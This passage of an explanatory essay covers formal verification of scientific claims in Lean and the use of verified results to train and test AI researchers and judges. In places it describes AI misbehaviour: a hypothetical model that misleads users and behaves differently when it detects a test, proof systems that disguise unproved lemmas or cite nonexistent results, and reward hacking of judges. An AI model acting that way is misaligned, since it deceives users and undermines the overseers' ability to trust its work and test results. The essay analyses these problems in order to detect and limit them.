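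Bobbin and colleagues then formalized the BET theory of 1938, in which molecules pile up in many layers. Its derivation adds up infinitely many layers, each *x* times the size of the one before. The sums are finite only if *x* is between 0 and 1. *LeanBET* (Ugwuanyi, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original derivation omits this condition. The 1938 paper also argues that *x* reaches 1 exactly when the gas is about to condense. Bobbin and colleagues had trouble reproducing that argument in Lean, so they assumed its conclusion, and their formal result depends on that assumption.

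None of this shows that the BET model is true. The model assumes, among other things, that all sites on the surface are alike, which is only roughly right for many materials.

In physics, deciding what to formalize is often the hard part, because papers mix definitions, approximations and interpretation. PhysLib, which Tooby-Smith started, grew out of *HepLean* (2024), a Lean library for high-energy physics. (*Lean4Physics* (2025) has a different library of the same name.) PhysLib has a carefully reviewed core and a second layer, PhyslibAlpha, with lighter review. Krippendorf and colleagues recommend testing definitions against symmetries, limits and special cases. They also warn about theorems with impressive names that are true by definition, as one of FormalFlow's lemmas is. A reader who sees "energy conservation" verified should check that the definition of the system doesn't already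 assume it.

Formalization is most valuable where the derivation is in doubt. Bernstein lists a 2022 paper in quantum information theory that found an error in a 2010 proof of the generalized quantum Stein's lemma. According to the paper, the error put several established results into question. Lean has since checked a corrected proof of the lemma, and the work revealed further small imprecisions.

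Economics is similar. Garg's workflow puts each paper's definitions and theorem statements into one short file, so a person can compare them with the paper without reading the proofs. The process is fast because nobody has to validate the supporting library. *EconCSLib* (2026), by Bei and colleagues, describes a separate library of the same name, in which human experts write the main definitions. Neither approach can show that bidders in a real auction behave like those in the model.

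### Data, experiments and interpretation

In statistical and computational studies, a rerun can verify the reported numbers, but many papers can't be checked this way because the data or working code is missing. Lean can sometimes verify the analysis program as well. When 61 laboratories calculated surface areas from the same adsorption measurements, the highest and lowest results for some materials differed by more than a factor of five, largely because the BET method does not specify which range of pressures to use. A program called BETSI tries every range, discards those that fail physical criteria, and chooses among the rest by a fixed rule. Ugwuanyi and colleagues wrote a version in Lean and proved that it follows the rule. On 18 of 19 datasets it agreed with the original to machine precision, and on the remaining one it differed by 0.03%.

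The proof is about exact real numbers, while the program computes with rounded ones, so the comparison with BETSI is still necessary. A proof that the program follows the rule also does not show that the rule finds the true surface area, but it removes one source of disagreement, because two laboratories that run the program on the same data will get the same answer.

Machine learning experiments run entirely on computers, so anyone can recompute a score if the authors release the model, the test and the scoring code. Repeating the training, however, may cost millions of dollars. A single score may also be a poor guide to the model. GPT-5.4's score on the same reproduction tasks, for example, nearly doubled after a change of scaffold. Some narrow properties can be proved. Krippendorf and colleagues mention ∂-CROWN, a method that certifies how closely a neural network satisfies a differential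 equation throughout a region, not just at tested points. Bounding the network's distance from the true solution takes further assumptions.

In laboratory and field research, the calculations are easy to check, but the measurements are not. If a sample was contaminated, usually only a new experiment can reveal it.

Interpretive work is the hardest to verify. Krippendorf and colleagues argue that formalizing history could do more harm than good, because the result would look trustworthy without being so. Their argument is convincing for claims about why a war began, but history books also contain claims that anyone can check, such as the date of a letter or the wording of a quotation. Checking these is worthwhile as long as nobody presents it as a check of the book's thesis. AI judges are not yet a good substitute for formal checks either. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot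 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in a test by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems.

### A theorem about debate and claims about AI behaviour

AI safety research includes both theorems and claims about how models behave. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove a theorem about supervising AI systems whose work is too long for people to check. Their example is a review of whether caffeine helps students learn, which requires many judgements about which studies are sound. In simplified form, the protocol works like this:

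1. Model A carries out the task step by step. Wherever the task calls for a human judgement, A states how likely a person is to say yes.
2. Model B follows along and may stop A at any step that it considers wrong.
3. If B stops A, people judge that one step. A wins if their answers are close enough to A's stated probability, and B wins otherwise.
4. If B never stops A, A's final answer stands.

The honest side provably wins with probability at least 3/5, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that probability. The number of human judgements depends on *K*, not on the length of the task. *K* measures how strongly the final answer reacts to small changes in individual judgements.

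The theorem is exact, and the researchers formalized it in Lean. The Lean version takes its random numbers from an external source instead of having the two models generate them together. It also uses different constants, which are more trustworthy than the printed ones, according to the paper. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, calls the theorem "fairly simple" and the paper "just a baby step".

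The theorem may offer less than people want from debate. It saves human effort only if *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps, and for some tasks *K* is too large. For example, a plan might have 1,000 steps and be acceptable only if people would approve all of them. *K* would then have to be well below 32. But if the chance of approval at each step falls from 1 to 0.999, the chance that people approve the whole plan falls from 1 to 0.37, so *K* is at least 632. Even when *K* is 1, the printed protocol requires 192 × 150² × ln 100, or about 20 million, judgements of the disputed step. That number doesn't grow with the task, as the theorem guarantees, but it is probably larger than most readers would expect from the phrase "a constant amount of human judgement". A protocol with better constants might need fewer judgements.

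The premises about the world are also strong. The proof treats human judgement as answering yes to each question with a fixed probability, and the models have to predict those probabilities accurately. Real judges get tired, and a clever debater may persuade them of something false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list fallible judges as an open problem. Another open problem is obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument whose flaw is extremely hard to find. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) explores protocols with one model instead of two, but a theorem about those would also need premises about people and models.

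Whether trained models actually debate honestly is an empirical question, which Lean can't answer. Suppose a study reports that a model misled its user in 24 of 200 test conversations, or 12%. Other researchers can do several things:

- They can run the scoring code on the saved conversations, which verifies the count of 24.
- They can hold 200 new conversations with the same model. Chance alone would allow a true rate between about 8% and 17%, so a second result of 10% would be no surprise.
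- They can write their own scenarios, to find out whether the result depends on the original prompts.

None of these checks shows how often the model misleads people in ordinary use, especially if it behaves differently when it detects a test. If the developer withdraws the model, only the first check remains possible. The broader claim that a model is "safe" is too vague for any of them to verify.

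### One paper, four claims

Many papers combine several kinds of claim. Imagine one about a contagious disease and letters that remind people to get vaccinated. In its model, each infected person would infect *R* others if nobody were immune. If a share *v* of the population is vaccinated and everybody mixes evenly, each person infects *R*(1 − *v*) others, so one case leads to (*R*(1 − *v*))ⁿ cases after *n* rounds. The paper claims that:

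1. outbreaks die out if *v* is greater than 1 − 1/*R*;
2. in a simulated city of a million people, where unvaccinated people tend to meet each other, an outbreak infects 45 people on average if *R* is 3 and *v* is 70%;
3. vaccination coverage is 68% in towns that sent letters and 64% in similar towns that didn't, a difference of 4 points with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 6;
4. sending letters prevents outbreaks.

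The theorem can go into Lean:

```lean
theorem dies_out (R v : ℝ) (hR : 0 < R) (hv : v ≤ 1)
    (h : 1 - 1 / R < v) :
    Filter.Tendsto (fun n : ℕ => (R * (1 - v)) ^ n)
      Filter.atTop (nhds 0)
```

The last two lines state that the number of cases approaches 0 as *n* grows. The theorem is verified once Lean has accepted a proof and somebody has compared the statement with the paper. But the statement doesn't mention people or diseases, so a reader still has to decide whether the formula describes an outbreak.

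Rerunning the simulation can verify that the code produces the average of 45. A checker can also test the code on a case with a known answer. Without clustering, each person infects 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 others, so an outbreak should infect about 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10 people. If the code gives 25, it has a bug that an ordinary rerun would have repeated.

Other researchers can rerun the regression to verify the 4 points, reanalyse the data with other control variables, or collect data from other towns.

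No rerun or formal proof can verify the causal conclusion. Towns that send letters may also have better clinics, which would raise coverage without any letters. To test whether the letters raise coverage, a council could draw lots to decide which towns send them. Even if the letters do raise coverage from 64% to 68%, the conclusion also depends on *R*. With *R* = 3, the theorem puts the threshold at 66.7%, so the letters would lift coverage above it. With *R* = 3.2, the threshold is 68.75% and 68% is too low, but the theorem, the simulation and the regression would still pass all their checks.

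| Claim | Label after successful checks |
|---|---|
| Theorem | Verified in Lean, with the statement compared by a named person |
| Simulation | Average verified by rerunning the code |
| Regression | Estimate verified by rerunning the code, and conclusion verified by reanalysis or replication if somebody has done these |
| Causal conclusion | Not verified, and unflagged if nobody has reported an error |

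Calling the whole paper "verified" would imply that Lean had checked the claim a health minister would act on, which it had not. Lean could check a conditional version of that claim, that outbreaks die out if coverage reaches 68%, *R* is 3 and people mix evenly. Stating the claim this way would be accurate and would show the minister which assumptions to ask about.

### How far can the verifiable part grow?

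Optimists expect formal checks to spread well beyond mathematics. Bobbin and colleagues proposed a library of formally proved theories from every field of science. Krippendorf and colleagues believe that Lean code will become a common first check on papers in mathematical fields. They also hope to formalize the link between an experimental procedure and the quantity it is supposed to measure. They disclose an interest in this, since Tooby-Smith has a role in PhysLib and Sarra works for a company that builds formalization tools. But costs have fallen fast enough to make the forecast plausible. Garg estimates that formalizing one paper uses about a week's allowance of a $200-a-month AI subscription.

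In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents wrote. Similarly, according to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of these evaluations useful.

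This is good evidence of a gap, but weaker evidence that the gap is growing. Showing growth would take repeated measurements on comparable tasks, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly. The gap also concerns what AI does well, which is different from what people can check. An AI system could become excellent at choosing research questions while its choices remained just as hard to verify.

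The two views are therefore compatible. AI can make far more theorems, programs and calculations checkable at a price ordinary researchers can afford. It can also help with faithfulness, by proposing tests that a wrong definition would fail. But Krippendorf and colleagues warn that when proofs arrive quickly, people feel little pressure to read them, so checked proofs may accumulate faster than anyone compares their statements with the intended meaning.

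Debate might extend verification to tasks that depend on human judgement, if its premises hold. It applies to work that people could in principle check step by step, given enough time. Premises about the world are harder to verify. AI could reduce the cost of checking the theorem, the simulation and the regression in the vaccination paper to a few dollars, but to test the causal conclusion, somebody would still have to send the letters and wait for the results.

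## How to use verified results to train and test AI researchers

An AI system that does research has to learn to tell sound work from unsound work, and so does a *judge*, a model that only estimates whether someone else's claim is right. Developers need examples of both kinds of work to train either one. Retractions and corrections provide examples of unsound work. Sound work is harder to identify, because a paper may be unflagged only because nobody has checked it. Verified claims help fill this gap, but they are not representative of research in general.

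### What a verified label adds

In the earlier example of 1,000 papers, 200 are wrong, readers have flagged 20 of those, and 18.4% of the unflagged papers are wrong. Suppose that somebody now draws 300 of the 1,000 papers at random and puts each one through a check. On average, 60 of them are wrong. The check passes 80% of the correct papers, since the others are too hard to formalize or have lost their data. It also passes 2% of the wrong ones, because somebody misstated the claim and the misstated version happens to be true. On average, the results are:

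| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 240 correct papers | 192 | 48 |
| 60 wrong papers | 1.2 | 58.8 |
| Share wrong | 0.6% | 55% |

In general, if a share *a* of papers is wrong, and the check passes a share *p* of the correct papers and a share *q* of the wrong ones, then

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{aq}{aq + (1-a)p}, \qquad P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{a(1-q)}{a(1-q) + (1-a)(1-p)}.$$

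The quality of the verified set depends mostly on *q*, the share of wrong papers that pass. If *q* rises from 2% to 20%, the share of verified papers that are wrong rises from 0.6% to 5.9%. With *q* at 2%, raising *p*, the share of correct papers that pass, from 80% to 100% would only lower that share from 0.6% to 0.5%. Someone who wants clean training data should therefore compare formal statements with the printed ones before trying to get more papers through the check.

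With these labels, a developer no longer has to assume a paper is correct because nobody has reported an error in it. The roughly 193 verified papers can serve as examples of sound work, and the unchecked papers can stay unlabeled. Papers with confirmed errors are much better examples of unsound work than papers that failed verification, because 45% of the failures are correct.

A random check also shows how common errors are, which flags alone cannot. If a share *s* of the checked papers passes, the share with errors is *a* = (*p* − *s*)/(*p* − *q*). Here *s* is 0.644, so *a* is 20%, the correct value, with a 95% confidence interval from about 13% to 27%. The formula requires good estimates of *p* and *q*, which a developer could get by planting errors in some papers and auditing a sample of the results.

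Verified papers are just as useful for testing a judge. Suppose a judge objects to 90% of wrong papers and 10% of correct ones. It will object to 24.7% of the unflagged papers, so a tester who assumes the unflagged papers are all correct will estimate a false alarm rate more than twice the true one. It will object to 10.5% of the verified papers, which is close to its true false alarm rate of 10%.

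### How a judge can learn the wrong lesson

Some correct papers are easier to check than others. Suppose that half of the papers are in fields that Lean's library covers well, where 95% of correct papers pass, and half are in other fields, where only 65% do, for an average of 80%. Suppose also that 20% of the papers in each half are wrong. About 76% of the papers in the first half will then pass, but only 52% of those in the second. A judge that learns to predict which papers pass will learn to recognize papers that are easy to check, and will rate the second half much lower even though its papers are just as likely to be correct.

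The bias gets worse when people choose what to check. A judge trained to separate verified papers from the rest may mostly learn which topics attract people who write Lean.

Existing collections lean heavily towards such topics. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) presents a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, of which 1,642 are open problems. More than half of the statements are in number theory and combinatorics. Its developers acknowledge that Mathlib's coverage limits what they can include, and that they favour famous conjectures and the problems of Paul Erdős, a mathematician who posed hundreds. AI's greatest successes in mathematics have also come from Erdős problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), and mathematicians are still working out what makes these problems unusual.

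One remedy is to label claims instead of papers. If a paper has a verified theorem and a doubtful causal conclusion, a judge should get the theorem as an example of sound work and the conclusion as an unlabeled example. *Formal Conjectures* already labels each statement separately, as an open problem, a solved one, textbook material or a test of a definition.

Choosing which claims to check at random removes the bias of human selection. If a fully random sample is too expensive, a developer can check some kinds of claims more often than others, record each claim's chance of being selected, and weight the results to correct for it. A claim with a one in ten chance of selection then counts ten times. Reweighting can't help in a field where no claim ever passes, because there are no verified claims to give more weight to.

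Even a random sample doesn't remove the difference in pass rates, but a developer who knows *p* for each field can correct for it. In the example, the formula for *a* gives 20% for both halves when *p* is 95% for one and 65% for the other.

It also helps to record the outcome of each check precisely:

| Outcome | What it shows | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Not attempted | Nothing | Leave unlabeled |
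| Failed | Little, unless similar claims nearly always pass | Leave unlabeled, but record the effort |
| Disproved | The formal statement is false | Example of a wrong claim, once somebody has confirmed that the statement is faithful |
| Proved | The formal statement is true | Example of a correct claim, on the same condition |

A failed proof attempt often reflects the limits of the system that made it. The automated prover *h1* (2026) hit a time limit in Lean on every attempt at Erdős problem 125, although another system had already proved the result. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that a commercial Lean agent failed on two papers after tens of hours, while LeanMarathon's own system formalized all seven of the papers' target theorems. Nobody has confirmed most of the 1,109 disproofs in Formal Papers, so they should stay unlabeled for now.

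### Proof checkers as rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a score and changes so as to score higher. A proof checker can provide the score at almost no cost and without a human grader. An early method from OpenAI works like this:

1. People collect statements of varying difficulty, without proofs.
2. The system tries to prove them, and at first manages only a few.
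3. The developers add each new proof to the training data and retrain the system.
4. The improved system tries again, and proves harder statements.

After eight rounds, the system solved 41.2% of miniF2F, a set of school competition problems. The previous record was 29.3%. *Formal Conjectures* reports that systems now routinely solve over 99% of the set.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines this kind of training with search. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how the system first learns to imitate the next step in human-written proofs from Mathlib, then explores a tree of possible steps. If a step splits the goal into several parts, all of them need proofs, so the search starts with the part that looks hardest. Most of the practice problems are ordinary mathematics translated automatically into Lean. The system can also continue to train while it works on a difficult problem.

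Translation errors matter less here than for a judge. A mistranslated problem is a different problem, but a valid proof of it is still good practice. The same proof would be a harmful example for a judge if the original claim were labeled correct.

A checker also helps a model that has finished training, by telling it what is wrong with a draft. *Formal Conjectures* tests this on 100 statements with known answers, half of them research results and the rest easier:

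| Model | One attempt without Lean | Several turns with Lean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 26.5% | 62.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.7% | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.6% | 68.0% |

Some of the improvement must come from having more turns, whatever the feedback, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of extra turns from the effect of feedback. Competition problems are now too easy to be very informative. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two systems that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for university students, and a third that solved 11.

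### The search for proofs of Erdős problems

Open problems are a harder test, and a checker is especially useful for them because nobody has an answer key. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran a Google DeepMind system called AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 Erdős problems that had a formal statement at the time. It works as follows:

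1. A user supplies a Lean file with the statement, puts `sorry` in place of the proof, and marks which parts the system may change.
2. A language model edits the proof. Lean compiles it after each turn, and the model sees any error messages.
3. The model can send a lemma to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure.
4. Cheaper models compare unfinished proofs and rank them, and the system builds on the most promising ones. Lean can't do this, because it gives no credit for a proof that is half right.
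5. A separate program checks that the statement is unchanged and that the proof is complete.

The system solved nine of the 353 problems (2.5%), two of which had been open for 56 years. Experts then confirmed that each formal statement matched the original problem.

An earlier Google DeepMind search, which produced proofs in ordinary language, shows how much work the checker saves. *LeanMarathon* reports that only 6.5% of the 200 graded candidate solutions were "meaningfully correct", so graders had to judge about 15 candidates for each good one. Kevin Barreto described in the Zulip Chat Archive pushing for formalization in that project, but the idea was rejected because of the effort needed to check the statements. With AlphaProof Nexus, experts had to read closely only the statements the system had proved.

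The cost was a few hundred dollars per problem, not counting the search for problems the system could solve. If every attempt had cost $300, the whole run would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solved problem.

Tsoukalas and colleagues later tried simpler versions on the nine solved problems. A strong general language model that only alternated between writing proofs and compiling them to check them solved all nine, although on two of the problems it cost two to five times as much as the full system. AlphaProof alone solved none, and neither did the simple version with smaller models.

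Newer general models do better still. AlphaProof Nexus proved 44 of 492 conjectures (9%) from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. *OEIS Open* (2026) gives general models the same 492 conjectures and a budget of $50 per conjecture, similar to the cost of AlphaProof Nexus. Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22%, GPT-5.5 26% and Claude Opus 4.8 30%. On a subset of 100 conjectures, with a budget of $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44%.

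Announced successes are a poor guide to what AI can do, because companies rarely publish their failures. Tao had raised this problem, and *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, addresses it by testing models on a fixed list of problems. Bloom chose 68 of 652 open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty, and each model had $300 per problem to find a proof or disproof in Lean without human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and four other models solved none.

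This design measures a real success rate, but very imprecisely. The 95% confidence interval for two successes in 68 runs is about 0.4% to 10%, and a model that solved none could still have a true rate of 5%. The test therefore can't establish that GPT-6 Astra is better than the others.

A fixed list of open problems also goes out of date. Since *Formal Conjectures* froze one set of 100, its developers have reclassified 17 as solved. Three of those had already been settled in the literature, so a model could have received credit for someone else's discovery.

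### Proofs that pass and miss the point

When real successes are rare, misstated problems can account for many of the passes. If 2% of the 353 formal Erdős statements were accidentally easy and the system proved all of those, it would add about seven worthless proofs to the nine good ones, making up 44% of the passes. The same 2% did little harm among the 300 papers because most of those were correct and passed.

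Tsoukalas and colleagues describe several passes of this sort:

- Erdős problem 125 asks about the density of a set of whole numbers, meaning roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. There are several definitions of density. The system found a proof using one of them, but the question made better sense with another, called lower density. After the correction, the system solved that version too. The same thing happened with part of problem 741.
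- A problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green asks whether two collections of functions are the same. The system solved it for functions whose values are real numbers, but Green had meant complex numbers. Numerical experiments then suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the system proved that it worked.

In both cases the system proved the statement it was given without cheating, and a person had to notice that the statement differed from the one intended. *Formal Conjectures* also uses manual inspection and two checking tools, one of them comparator, to guard against proofs that pass the kernel by changing the surrounding definitions.

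In a sample of failed proofs, the system often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in other words, even when instructed not to. In other cases, it left a lemma unproved and described it as an established result when no such result existed. Lean rejected all of these proofs because they still contained `sorry`, but a reward that gave partial credit for each proved lemma would have encouraged such proofs.

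Training increases the risk, because a system rewarded for empty proofs will produce more of them. Developers can make such proofs less likely by testing the definitions first. For the number sequences, AlphaProof Nexus had to prove that each formal definition gave the correct first few terms before attempting the conjecture. Developers can also use the system to find misstatements, since an unexpectedly easy proof or disproof often reveals one. Proof attempts, together with human review, have helped fix 291 misstatements in *Formal Conjectures*.

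### Does the training carry over to work without a checker?

Most research has no proof checker, so training on verified results would be far more valuable if it also improved judgement of work that can't be formally checked. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, using models that score every step of an argument.

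They had language models solve formal problems step by step, and used automatic tools to label each step. Suppose that the premises are "A implies B", "B implies C" and A. A model first infers B from A and "A implies B", which is valid. It then infers C from B and "A implies B", which is not, because that step needs "B implies C". The tool finds the mistake by looking for a case in which everything the step relies on is true and its conclusion is false. Kamoi and colleagues collected 40,000 labeled steps in this way, half of them wrong, and trained two small models on them. They then tested the models on problems in ordinary language:

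| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, before → after | Qwen 2.5 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Telling correct from wrong steps in mathematics | 67.4 → 77.3 | 75.9 → 85.8 |
| Choosing among seven solutions, mathematics | 53.0 → 54.7 | 64.8 → 66.2 |
| Choosing, logic | 48.9 → 50.6 | 54.2 → 56.6 |
| Choosing, whether one sentence follows from another | 47.8 → 55.6 | 58.4 → 58.4 |
| Choosing, general knowledge without mathematics | 56.8 → 54.8 | 58.0 → 60.4 |
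| Choosing, puzzles about time, objects and sorting | 74.0 → 80.0 | 69.7 → 70.7 |

The first row shows the percent chance that the judge scores a random correct step above a random wrong one, so guessing would give 50. The other rows show the percentage of problems for which the judge chose a solution with the right answer.

The training clearly helped the judges find mistakes in informal mathematics. The last three rows are furthest from the training data. Llama improved a lot on two of them and got slightly worse on the third, while none of Qwen's changes was statistically significant. A newer and stronger model, Qwen 3 4B, rose only from 86.5% to 87.2% on a selection of the tasks. The benefit may be even smaller for today's best models.

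The training also made one judge, Llama, too strict. One solution included a step that rounded 5.444… to 5.44, which was harmless because the problem asked for a whole number. Llama's score for that step fell from 1.00 to 0.68. A formal tool would be right to reject the rounding, but a judge of empirical papers would be useless if it objected to every rounded number.

Kamoi and colleagues could score all of these tasks because the answers are known. They tested transfer from formal to informal reasoning, but not to open questions such as whether a study's conclusion follows from its data. *VeriBound* (2026) raises the question of why labels from formal tools should help at all with tasks that no such tool can check, and notes that no existing theory gives an upper limit on how often a judge trained on those labels would be wrong on such tasks.

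A closer test would train a judge on verified mathematics and then measure how well it predicts which empirical findings will replicate. On SCORE's 274 claims, a judge that always predicts success would be right 55.1% of the time. With that many claims, chance can move a judge's accuracy by about six points either way, so a score of 58% would be very little evidence of skill. The judge also must not have been trained on the results, which is hard to guarantee now that they are public.

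A judge that does well on a test may still fail as a source of rewards, because training pushes a system towards whatever the judge overrates. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that a judge trained on correct labels was "prone to rapid reward hacking" when used this way. One defence is to combine a judge with a checker. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a training method for code-writing models that rewards good reasoning only if the finished program is correct, so persuasive reasoning that leads to a wrong program gets no reward. This method can't help with a claim unless there is a checker for the final result.

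### Should AI learn from formal mathematics alone?

Szegedy (2019) argued in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* that learning to translate mathematics into formal language might be the most promising way for AI to acquire general reasoning in mathematics and computer science. A summary of a later interview on The TWIML AI Podcast adds the safety argument that language models reason informally and can make mistakes or be subverted, while formal systems can supply provably correct reasoning and verifiable training data.

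The most extreme version of this idea is to train a system only on formalized mathematics. Every theorem in its training data would then follow from the axioms, so nobody would have to guess which papers were right, and a checker could generate as many new labels as needed. But the system also has to read ordinary language to translate it, so even Szegedy's proposal needs text that no checker has verified.

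The main objection is that a kernel such as Lean's labels proofs only as valid or invalid, so it would treat an important theorem and a pointless one the same way. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Bessis considers one theorem from an old, unsubmitted preprint to be his second-best result, yet he calls it "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are right. The achievement was finding those preliminaries.

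Verification also doesn't show whether a result is new. An AI proof of Erdős problem 397 was correct, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the problem had already appeared in a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A result's importance can also depend on which case it settles. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample, found with Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture, which is about when a polynomial map has an inverse, is famous, but the same paper says that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

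An AI researcher trained on formal mathematics alone would have no reason to prefer an important theorem to a trivial one, so the objection is decisive against training one that way. The objection is much weaker if the system learns to reason from formal results and learns which questions are worth asking from other sources, including people's judgements.

A theorem's usefulness might serve as a partial label for its importance. *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (Alonso, 2026) reviews a proposal by seven members of the Lean community. One of the proposal's points, in Alonso's summary, is that a formal artifact nobody uses is worth little. Developers could reward a system according to how often later proofs rely on its theorems. They would have to exclude the system's own proofs from the count, or it could raise its score by citing itself.

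*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports formalizing mathematics on a large scale but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Training data is one place where that could happen. If a library defines a concept badly, every theorem that uses the definition can still be valid, but a model trained on those theorems will become good at reasoning about the wrong concept.
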